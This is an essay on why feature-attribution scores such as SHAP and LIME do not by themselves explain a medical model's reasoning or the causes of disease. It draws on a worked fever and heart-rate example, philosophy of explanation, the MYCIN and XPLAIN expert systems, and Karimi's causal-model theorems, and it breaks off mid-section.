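# Why feature attribution does not explain a model's reasoning, and what causal knowledge an explanation needs

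## What does a feature attribution say about a prediction?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a predictive model, a program that takes a set of measurements and estimates something not yet known. For instance, a hospital model might use a patient's temperature, heart rate, age and blood results to estimate the chance that the patient has an infection. The measurements are the model's inputs, or features, and the estimate for one patient is a prediction. A feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to one prediction. It might attribute most of a high predicted risk to temperature, some to heart rate, and almost none to age.

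People want such scores because the numbers inside a modern model rarely stand for anything a doctor would recognise. No programmer writes the model's rules. Instead, training adjusts thousands or millions of these numbers until the outputs fit past cases. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using school grades. A linear model that predicts pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades has a coefficient of 0.77, which a researcher can read directly as the strength of the association. A neural network with all the available inputs cuts the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its individual weights corresponds to anything about pupils.

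When medical researchers use feature attribution, they mostly use a method called SHAP. In *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), 56 of the reviewed studies (29.5%) used explanation methods, most often SHAP. In another review, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies that explained their models used SHAP.

### How the methods assign credit

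Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this to image classifiers, computing the gradient for every pixel and displaying the result as a "saliency map". But a gradient can be zero even when the input mattered. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole output. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral starting point to the actual input.

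*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which estimates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In SHAP, the team members are the model's inputs, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction and a baseline.

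That point of comparison, either the patient or the population average, is called the reference. Assigning credit makes no sense without one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan observe that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) gives a clinical example, in which a blood pressure's distance from the typical value may indicate risk, though the blood pressure by itself does not.

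In words, the Shapley value works like this. Start at the reference, with none of the patient's inputs known. Reveal the inputs one at a time and write down how far the output moves at each step. How far it moves for a given input depends on what is already known, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, the score of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

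where *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The bracket is the step that *i* adds to the group. The fraction in front, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* in a random order.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a fixed choice of *v*, no other scores meet three conditions at once. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. An input that is missing from the case must score zero. And if a change to the model never reduces an input's contribution, whatever the other inputs are, that input's score must not fall. Because *n* inputs form 2ⁿ groups, exact scores are generally impractical to compute beyond about 20 inputs, so SHAP software usually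 samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. The theorem also does not determine *v*. Most models cannot run with the temperature field blank, so somebody has to decide what to put there, and researchers disagree about how.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model takes two yes-or-no inputs for each of 1,000 hospital patients: fever (38.0 °C or more) and fast heart rate (100 beats a minute or more).

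| Group | Patients | With an infection | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 600 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Fever only | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Fast heart rate only | 200 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Both signs | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |

The outputs exactly match the share of infections in each group, so model error does not explain any of what follows. Real systems do the same thing on a larger scale. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict sepsis (organ failure caused by infection) up to six hours ahead. They used hourly records from 40,336 intensive-care patients, with temperature and heart rate among the 40 inputs, and then applied SHAP.

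The model outputs 0.60 for a patient with both fever and a fast heart rate, and 0.05 for a reference patient with neither. Starting from the reference, adding fever first raises the output by 0.25, to 0.30, and adding fast heart rate then raises it by another 0.30. In the other order, fast heart rate raises the output by only 0.10, and fever then raises it by 0.45. The average for fever is (0.25 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.35, and the average for fast heart rate is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. These averages sum to 0.55, the difference between the two patients' outputs.

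Now let the reference be the population average. Of the 1,000 patients 150 have an infection, so the starting point is 0.15. The average output for the 200 patients with fever is 0.45, and for the 300 with a fast heart rate it is 0.30. Revealing fever first moves the output from 0.15 to 0.45 and then to 0.60. Revealing heart rate first moves it from 0.15 to 0.30 and then to 0.60. In either order fever earns 0.30 and heart rate 0.15, a total of 0.45. (The other common way of filling the blank ignores the tendency of the two signs to occur together. It happens to give the same averages here, though usually it would not.)

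So fever can score 0.35 or 0.30 for the same patient, model and prediction, depending on the reference, and both scores are correct. If the reference were a patient with fever and a normal pulse, fever would score 0 and heart rate 0.30. Published SHAP scores depend on the reference in the same way. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) reports that patient 22's scores sum to −0.1915, which puts the predicted risk about 36% below that of the "average" patient. It also cautions that this average patient may not resemble a typical clinical case.

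The score of 0.35 means that, starting from a patient with neither fever nor a fast heart rate, adding this patient's fever raises the model's output by 35 percentage points on average over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Deleting the fever from this patient's record would lower the output by 0.45, not 0.35, because it would leave a patient with only a fast heart rate, for whom the output is 0.15. The score also does not carry over to other patients. For a patient with fever alone, fever's score is 0.25 against the same reference.

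*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes how a doctor could misread a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old's age in a model of heart disease. The value does not imply that similar patients have similar values, or that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. In one of the paper's examples, older patients have higher SHAP values for age, but raising only this patient's age lowers the model's output.

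### The model's why and the world's why

The question "Why is this patient's risk 0.60?" can be about the model or about infection, and the Shapley values provide only part of the answer in either case.

Attribution scores don't show how the model combined the inputs. In the example, fever alone adds 0.25 to the output, fast heart rate alone adds 0.10, and having both adds a further 0.20. The Shapley value divides that extra 0.20 equally between the two signs, so fever scores 0.35 and fast heart rate scores 0.20. A different model that always adds 0.35 for fever and 0.20 for fast heart rate, with no interaction between them, would produce the same prediction and the same scores for the patient with both signs. But it would output 0.40 for patients with only fever and 0.25 for those with only fast heart rate, where the first model would output 0.30 and 0.15. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledged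 in 2017 that their own attribution method had not addressed the interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

The scores don't explain why fever and a fast heart rate accompany infection. The calculation used four outputs and a count of patients, but no facts about the body. If the fever column were relabeled "admitted on a Tuesday" and the counts stayed the same, it would still get a score of 0.35.

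Freiesleben and colleagues call the two kinds of inquiry model audit and scientific inference. In a model audit, the auditor studies the model itself, for example to find faults or check that it complies with the law, and judges it sceptically against an outside standard. In scientific inference, the scientist uses the model to learn about what it represents, and has to trust it. They argue that much research on explanation conflates these goals, and that even a method designed for scientific inference reveals only associations unless the scientist adds further assumptions.

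In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use two cases to distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data. An applicant who was denied a loan needs to know what the bank's model did, however odd the model may be. A biologist looking for the genes that govern how a leukaemia responds to drugs cares about the process that generated the data, not the particular model, since many other models would fit the data equally well.

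Clinical papers increasingly state that feature attributions do not establish causes. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, fitted models to 27 groups of patients with different long-term conditions and found that red cell distribution width (a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size), age and magnesium often ranked high. They state that these scores neither show that an input causes sepsis nor confirm a biological mechanism. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a fertility study, similarly states that a high score for embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. These warnings are correct, but they do not explain why magnesium is linked with sepsis.

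### Terms for causes

An account of the world's why needs a vocabulary that the Shapley formula does not have.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects, without loops. An example is blocked coronary artery → damaged heart muscle → troponin (a protein that dying heart cells release) in the blood. Leaving out an arrow is also a causal claim. This graph has no arrow from troponin back to the muscle, so it implies that filtering troponin out of the blood would not heal the heart. Some medical studies now print such graphs next to their SHAP plots. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding deep in the brain, does so for pathways it calls hypothesised, and adds that SHAP does not infer causality. The arrows have to come from a source other than SHAP, and more than one graph would fit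 the table of 1,000 patients.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, whereas an observation only records the value X already has. In the table, 45% of patients with fever have an infection, compared with 7.5% of patients without fever. Suppose a doctor gives paracetamol to the patient with both signs, and the temperature falls to 37.0 °C while the heart rate stays high. The model's output drops from 0.60 to 0.15, but the bacteria are still there. A normal temperature is evidence against infection when it is simply observed, but not when paracetamol has produced it.

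*CAS* (2026) contrasts two expressions. SHAP and LIME explain *f*(*x*) − *f*_base, the prediction minus a reference prediction. An explanation of an intervention targets E[*Y*(*a*₁) − *Y*(*a*₀) | *X* = *x*], where *Y*(*a*₁) and *Y*(*a*₀) are the outcomes that the same sort of patient would have under two courses of action. For the patient with both signs, the prediction is 0.45 above the population average, but paracetamol presumably has almost no effect on whether that patient has an infection.

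A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even though neither causes the other. Smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer, so stained fingers predict lung cancer. A model given finger colour but not smoking history would rely on the colour, and SHAP would give it a high score, but cleaning the fingers would not prevent cancer. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that a high SHAP value may point to such a stand-in for an unmeasured variable.

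A collider, by contrast, is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can make unrelated causes look related. For example, high blood sugar can come from diabetes or from a sugary meal an hour ago. Suppose that recent meals are unrelated to diabetes across the whole population. Among people with the same high reading, those who have just eaten are still less likely to be diabetic, because the meal already accounts for the sugar. *cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses a diabetes example with this structure. One input is connected to diabetes only through a shared effect, but its ordinary Shapley values are negative, so high values of it count against diabetes. This is sound for prediction, because the input helps to interpret the shared effect, but the input does not protect against diabetes.

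A mechanism is the ordered set of parts and activities by which a cause produces its effect. When bacteria invade, immune cells release signalling proteins that trigger the production of prostaglandin E2 in the brain. Prostaglandin E2 raises the temperature that the hypothalamus, the body's thermostat, maintains. Shivering and narrowed blood vessels in the skin then warm the body to the new setting. A causal graph can represent this whole process as one arrow from infection to fever. A doctor asked how infection causes fever would describe the mechanism, which also explains how paracetamol can lower a fever without treating the infection, by interfering with the prostaglandin step.

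### What attribution is good for

Feature attribution is most useful for auditing a model, especially for exposing an input that should not matter. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. Because the training and validation data both had this flaw, a model that relied on the ID would have scored well on accuracy. A list of attribution scores with "patient ID" near the top would make the problem obvious.

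"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheist class. A second version, trained without many of these accidental words, was less accurate on the original test (88.6%) but more accurate on web pages about religion from elsewhere (69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the first). Crowd workers with no training in machine learning, given the explanations side by side, mostly picked the second version, whereas choosing by accuracy on the original test would have favored the first.

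Attribution also helps people who have to deal with the model as it is. Chen and colleagues simulated loan applicants who changed the inputs with the highest attribution scores to their average values, one after another, and tracked the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much faster when the scores credited only the inputs the model used than when they spread credit over correlated inputs. The applicant doesn't need to know whether those inputs cause default, because the model makes the decision. Where true outcomes arrive late or never, a change in the pattern of attributions can also be a sign that the data have drifted, which is the idea behind *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025).

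The best-known test of whether attribution can expose a model's faults used a classifier that told wolves from huskies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and behind no husky, and it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME had highlighted the relevant patches of each picture, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large, although the group was small and everyone answered the same questions twice, so the second look may have helped a little by itself. The shift also depended on the students already knowing that snow is not part of a wolf. A doctor who finds magnesium near the top of a list of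 attributions for sepsis can't judge it as easily, because the score is the same size whether magnesium plays a part in the illness, reflects a treatment, or merely marks the patients who were sickest to begin with.

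## What does asking why add to asking which inputs mattered?

A doctor who asks why a patient's risk is high may be told, "Because of temperature and heart rate." This answer accurately summarizes a feature attribution, but whether it is also an explanation depends on what an explanation must include. Philosophers of science have argued about that since the 1940s. Builders of medical programs faced the same problem in the 1970s, even though doctors could read every rule in those programs.

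### Laws and the barometer

The modern debate begins with the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means concerned with laws). Carl Hempel gave its most detailed and influential statement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. For Hempel, an explanation is an argument. Its premises must be true and include a law that the argument needs, and the fact to be explained must follow logically from them. For example, copper expands when heated, this wire is copper, and somebody heated it, so it expanded.

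The sentence about temperature and heart rate can become an argument of this kind. In the worked example, the model outputs 0.60 for every patient with both fever and a fast heart rate. This patient has both, so the output is 0.60. The conclusion follows from the premises, though a strict reader might object that a rule in one hospital's software is not a law of nature. The argument for the infection itself is weaker, since only 60 of the 100 patients with both signs had one. Hempel's separate account for statistical laws required the premises to make the outcome highly probable, and 60% hardly meets that requirement.

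A higher percentage would not help. For example, a storm usually follows when a barometer falls sharply, so one can infer from today's reading that a storm is likely. But the barometer does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. Similarly, a doctor can soundly infer an infection from a fever, but the fever doesn't explain why the patient is infected, because it is an effect of the infection.

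In 1971, Wesley Salmon dropped the requirement that an explanation derive the outcome. On his account, a factor matters if it changes the probability of the outcome when the other relevant factors stay the same. This test rules out a barometer reading as an explanation of a storm, because among days with equal air pressure the reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm. But the test can only rule it out if someone has measured the air pressure. Fever passes the test even though it is a symptom of infection, not a cause. Among patients with a normal pulse, the infection rate is 5% without fever and 30% with it, and among those with a fast pulse it is 15% without fever and 60% with it. As Freiesleben (2022) recounts in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, critics objected that Salmon had captured association and not causation, and causal accounts have been prominent since.

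### Interventions and mechanisms

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to intervention. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability, and an explanation has to show how Y would have differed if X had been different. For example, a barometer's reading can predict a storm but doesn't cause it, because turning the needle by hand would not stop the storm.

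For Woodward, an intervention on X must set X by itself, overriding X's usual causes, and must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X or go along with some other cause of Y. An antibiotic lowers a patient's temperature and ends the infection, but this does not make the temperature a cause of the infection, because the antibiotic works on the bacteria directly. Paracetamol comes closer to an intervention on temperature, and it lowers the temperature without ending the infection.

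On this account, "because of temperature and heart rate" is true of the model's output, since changing only the temperature field changes the output, but it is false of the infection. Even for the output, the sentence answers few what-if questions. For example, the doctor can't learn from it what the model would have estimated if the heart rate had been normal. The table of four outputs includes that estimate, so it explains the hypothetical model in Woodward's sense. The estimate can't be worked out from the Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.20, because they fit more than one such table.

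In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver ask more of an explanation. They argue that biologists explain something by describing its mechanism from the starting condition to the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a randomised trial, which can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. That claim is causal knowledge in Woodward's sense, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. A mechanistic explanation of a nerve impulse, by contrast, describes the cell membrane, the channels in it, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close.

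"Temperature and heart rate" is a list of two readings, with no description of what is happening in the body. A rough mechanism for the heart rate is that blood vessels widen in a serious infection, blood pressure tends to fall, and nerves make the heart beat faster to compensate. Warmer blood also speeds up the heart's natural pacemaker directly, by very roughly ten beats a minute for each degree. Part of the fast pulse may therefore come from the fever, in which case the two signs are partly the same evidence. The doctor needs to know this before giving paracetamol, because a slower pulse afterwards may only mean that the patient is cooler.

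Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Craver regards the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch" because it left out how the membrane channels open and close at the molecular level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that others think omitting detail can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm, and that some doubt that every explanation in the life sciences is mechanistic. Attribution scores are inadequate on either view of how much detail is needed, because they contain no steps.

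### Two kinds of evidence in medicine

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine usually takes evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. Under this view, known as the Russo–Williamson thesis, a trial that shows a drug works without showing how is usually not enough to establish a cause. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a confounder, but this is less likely when a mechanism is known. A mechanism may be real and still have no net effect because another process cancels it out, and only a comparison of outcomes can show whether this happens.

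Defenders of the thesis often cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 had the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The share of mothers who died fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many doctors still rejected the idea that something on their hands had caused the deaths, partly because Semmelweis could not give a convincing mechanism. Doctors came to accept the idea after germ theory supplied a mechanism.

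Critics draw the opposite lesson, since Semmelweis was right and women kept dying while the profession waited. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill included biological plausibility in his 1965 list of considerations for judging causation, but he declined to require it, because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. Some critics argue that good trials can do without mechanisms altogether. Phyllis Illari answered part of the criticism in 2011 by distinguishing what evidence is about from the method that produced it. On this reading, the thesis does not require separate laboratory work, because a single study can provide evidence of both a difference and a mechanism. Requiring evidence that some mechanism exists is also less demanding than requiring a full description of it. The weaker requirement is easier to reconcile with cases like aspirin, which had relieved pain for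 some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, but it rules out less.

By either side's standard, magnesium's high rank in a sepsis model is not enough to establish a cause.

### Readable rules, missing reasons

The history of expert systems suggests that explanations can lack reasons even when a system's rules are readable, unlike the weights of a neural network. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections using several hundred if-then rules that experts had helped write. When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type WHY.

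Clancey (1983) reproduces such a consultation in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints a rule that uses the answer to help settle whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. A second WHY brings up a rule that uses that conclusion to settle whether the patient has taken corticosteroids. A third brings up rule 543: if a patient has bacterial meningitis, is taking corticosteroids, and the evidence is only circumstantial, there is some evidence for *E. coli* (weight 0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or another species.

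These answers were faithful to what the program computed and, unlike attribution scores, showed how it combined its inputs. But a doctor could not learn from the program why steroids point to *E. coli*. They do so because they weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN had no record of this and did not need one to reach its conclusions.

Clancey ran into the problem while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule in particular had puzzled him: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System*, he recalls that in 1975 he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. His 1983 article supplies the missing chain:

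tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bones → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change to the body → do not give tetracycline

The causal chain matters most when a doctor has reason to break the rule. Doctors give doxycycline, a tetracycline, to children under eight with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever, because the disease can kill within days and stained teeth are a far smaller harm. The rule alone doesn't help with that decision, because it doesn't mention stained teeth or any other harm.

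Clancey found that different kinds of rules need different justifications. Some only classify, as when a laboratory finding identifies a bacterium. Others rest on definitions or on common knowledge, such as that male patients are not pregnant. For these, stating the definition or the fact is enough. A causal rule needs an account of the underlying process, which medicine often understands only in part. Sometimes the mechanism is well understood, and sometimes only a correlation is known. For most of MYCIN's causal rules, the direction of cause was known but the details were not.

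Asking why also has no natural stopping point. Each step in the tetracycline chain can be broken into further steps, which soon lead to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches ideas they already hold, which is why most readers are content to stop at stained teeth. But satisfaction is a poor guide to truth. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research discredited this explanation, though it still works as a memory aid.

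Clancey wrote a program to show what a better answer might look like. It restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. An organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and produces symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. Most rules supported only one step, so the reader had to fill in the others.

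Clancey did not conclude that MYCIN should have reasoned through such chains. When he asked doctors to justify the rules they followed, they often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively, because the intermediate steps are the same in case after case and don't need to be rehearsed. A program that worked through every causal step for each patient would be slow, and many of the steps cannot be observed. So the knowledge that makes a prediction efficient differs from the knowledge that justifies it. By 1993, Clancey saw justifications as records of why a rule's designers chose it and what had been wrong with earlier versions, and no longer as objective proof that the rule is correct.

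William Swartout looked for a way to keep that record. His test case was an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. When a doctor asked why the program had asked for the patient's calcium level, it replied that beginning therapy involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, points out that the programmer had the information needed for a better answer but never put it in the code. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for.

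His system, XPLAIN, therefore wrote the advice program itself and kept a trace of how it did so. It started from a store of causal facts, including that low potassium, high calcium, and too much digitalis each make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. It also had general principles of treatment, such as lowering the dose when a patient has a finding that causes a danger the drug also causes. XPLAIN searched the causal facts for findings that fit this principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a dosing step for each. When a user asked why the new program needed the potassium level, it could follow the trace back and answer that low potassium and digitalis both raise the same risk, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

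This way of working also exposed a medical error. The old program had treated myxedema, a disease of low thyroid function, as one more condition that makes the heart sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. When Swartout tried to derive that step, myxedema did not fit the causal pattern. The medical literature showed that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. Myxedema therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the body clears the drug. Even a faithful list of the factors behind a dose would have shown myxedema with its multiplier of 0.67 without revealing the error.

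XPLAIN covered only major parts of the digitalis program, and its causal facts and principles had to be written by hand. Swartout considered whether a system could instead work out the reasons behind an existing program from its code, but he thought this would take just as much medical knowledge, and several rationales might fit the same code. A trained neural network is a harder case because there may never have been a medical reason for any of its weights. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022), in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts disease from the activity of "housekeeping" genes, which every cell needs. An expert who knew exactly which genes the model used might still not know why they contribute to that disease.

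### The model or the phenomenon

Freiesleben adds a second distinction, between associations and causal effects, to the one between explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon it predicts. Together they give four kinds of explanation, and he uses a model of stroke risk to show that each kind suits a different person. The table applies the four kinds to fever in the worked example.

| What the explanation is about | Question about fever | Answer in the example | Who needs this kind, for a stroke model |
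|---|---|---|---|
| Model, association | How do outputs differ between patients with and without fever? | 0.45 and 0.075 on average | A doctor who disagrees with a prediction |
| Model, causal effect | What happens to the output if only the fever entry changes? | It drops from 0.60 to 0.15 for the patient with both signs | An insurer worried that people will game the system |
| Phenomenon, association | How does the share of infections differ? | 45% and 7.5% | A scientist looking for new predictors |
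| Phenomenon, causal effect | What happens to the infection if the fever goes down? | Presumably almost nothing | A patient who wants to lower the risk |

The two associations have the same values only because this model matches the data exactly. The causal answers differ greatly, and advice based on the wrong one can be harmful. Freiesleben argues that advice to people who want a better result should help them change the outcome itself, whereas advice based on the model alone may only show them how to get a better prediction. For instance, taking paracetamol before a check-up may only delay treatment.

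Explaining a model can help explain the phenomenon if there is good reason to think that the two correspond. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, not the model's complexity. For example, nobody can follow in detail the computation of a neural network that recognises skin cancer from photographs, but extensive research already connects a mole's appearance with cancer, so the network can add to what doctors understand. Another of her examples is a network trained to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its builders appealed to a theory about prenatal hormones, but Sullivan considers the evidence for that link too weak for the model to explain anything.

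MYCIN fits Sullivan's view well, since its rules were completely transparent but did not help a student who didn't know the medicine. But in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue that her claim holds only for a weak sort of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon with a network requires understanding the network too. Their objection is strong when a model relies on something unexpected. Research may connect moles with cancer, but it does not support the network's answers if the network is responding to the rulers that doctors tend to place beside suspicious moles. We can find that out only by examining the model.

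### Is a true causal model necessary?

Karimi (2026) makes the broadest claim for causal knowledge. He argues in *Position* that explaining AI is a causal problem throughout, and that researchers disagree about methods because they have neglected the causal model that would determine which explanations are right. He sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two are about the data (what explains their distribution, and what underlying factors generate them), two are about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal parts work), and two are about a decision (why the model made it, and why it would have differed with another input).

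His answer to all six is a structural causal model, written $\mathcal{M} = \langle U, V, F, P(U)\rangle$. *V* contains the variables of interest, such as infection and fever. *U* contains background factors from outside the model, and *P*(*U*) gives their probabilities. *F* is a set of equations, one for each variable in *V*, that compute its value from its direct causes and the background factors. Karimi proves two theorems about it:

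- **Sufficiency.** If the causal graph has no loops, there are no unmeasured confounders and the background factors are well defined, then full access to the true causal model is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely.
- **Necessity.** If another causal model differs from the true one in at least one equation, or in the probabilities of the background factors, then there is at least one of the six questions that it cannot answer accurately and completely.

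The sufficiency theorem relies on Judea Pearl's standard result that a complete causal model determines what people will observe, what will happen under any intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Karimi's setup almost immediately implies that answering all six questions correctly requires the true causal model. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that coincides exactly with the true causal model's prediction. He then assumes that the six questions are "separating", meaning that any two different causal models answer at least one of them differently. Any model other than the true one must therefore differ from it on some question, and by definition that answer is wrong. The proof offers no independent argument to a critic who doubts that every good explanation must match a causal model of the world.

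The assumption is also stronger than it looks. Suppose that in one model a hidden factor equals 1 for one patient in five, and those patients have a fever. In a second model, the factor equals 0 for one patient in five, and those patients have a fever. The equations and probabilities differ, but no observation, intervention on fever or what-if question about a patient could tell the two models apart. To distinguish them, one of the six questions has to ask for the hidden factors and equations themselves. Karimi's question about what generates the data can be read this way, but then it amounts to a request for the causal model.

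It is also unclear which system the true causal model describes. Karimi's notation separates the predictive model from the causal model of the world, and he notes that questions about a network's internal workings concern the network's own causal structure. But his proofs treat the network's inputs, internal layers and outputs as variables in the same causal model that generates the data. An engineer who wrongly believes that fever causes infection can still use the table of four outputs to work out the hypothetical model's output for any patient and how it would change with different inputs. The false belief leads to a wrong answer about what generates the data. The theorem guarantees only that some answer will be wrong, so it does not show that explaining what the model did requires knowing the causes of infection.

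Karimi anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that the theorems set out an ideal to approximate. He compares them to the Bayes optimal classifier, the predictor with the lowest possible error, which is a standard that people rarely reach. He accepts that finding causal structure in data is also a very hard problem, but prefers it to inventing more methods with no standard to judge them by. This is a reasonable defence of the theorems as a definition of the goal. The comparison with prediction is weaker, because anyone can measure a classifier's error on new patients, whereas checking a causal model usually takes experiments or strong assumptions.

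A causal model may also not be enough, because it can be used to answer questions only about the variables it includes. A model with a single arrow from tetracycline to stained teeth could be entirely correct and predict every effect of withholding the drug without showing a student how the drug reaches the teeth. Karimi stresses that the variables must suit the person asking, and that even a perfect causal model of individual pixels would not help until someone translated it into familiar concepts.

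He also concedes that associations may be enough when the aim is only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge a person needs depends on what they want to do. For example, a hospital can remove patients' ID numbers from a model's inputs without knowing what causes the disease.

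## How did the model itself use the inputs?

Two programs can give every patient the same risk but compute it differently. Suppose one hospital's program looks up the patient's risk in a table of the four outputs from the worked example. Another hospital's program first computes a variable that its programmers call "inflammation", adding two points for a fever and one for a fast heart rate. It then converts 0, 1, 2 or 3 points into a risk of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 or 0.60. Both programs output 0.60 for the patient with both signs.

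The Shapley values are the same too. The formula depends on a model only through *v*(*S*), the output when some of the inputs are known, which anyone can work out from the outputs without looking inside the program. So fever scores 0.35 and fast heart rate 0.20 in both hospitals, compared with a patient who has neither sign. Sarpong and Commey list this property among the axioms of feature attribution as "implementation invariance", which means that models with identical outputs get identical scores. A method that meets this requirement cannot show which route a program took from inputs to output, though the requirement is reasonable, since rewriting a program without changing any output should not change the scores.

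When a program has only two yes-or-no inputs, how it computes its output hardly matters, because anyone can check all four cases. Nobody can check every possible patient for a model with 40 inputs, so a doctor who trusts it with an unusual patient is relying on how it computes its output. The two programs also respond differently to internal changes. If a programmer fixes the inflammation variable at zero, the scoring program outputs 0.05 for everyone, but the lookup table has no such variable to fix.

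### Credit for an input the model ignores

Even the simpler question of which inputs mattered has no single answer. A model might use only the fever entry, and output 0.45 for patients with a fever and 0.075 for patients without one. Its average output over the 1,000 patients is again 0.15. For the patient with both signs, an attribution method may or may not give heart rate any credit, depending on how it fills in an input that it treats as unknown.

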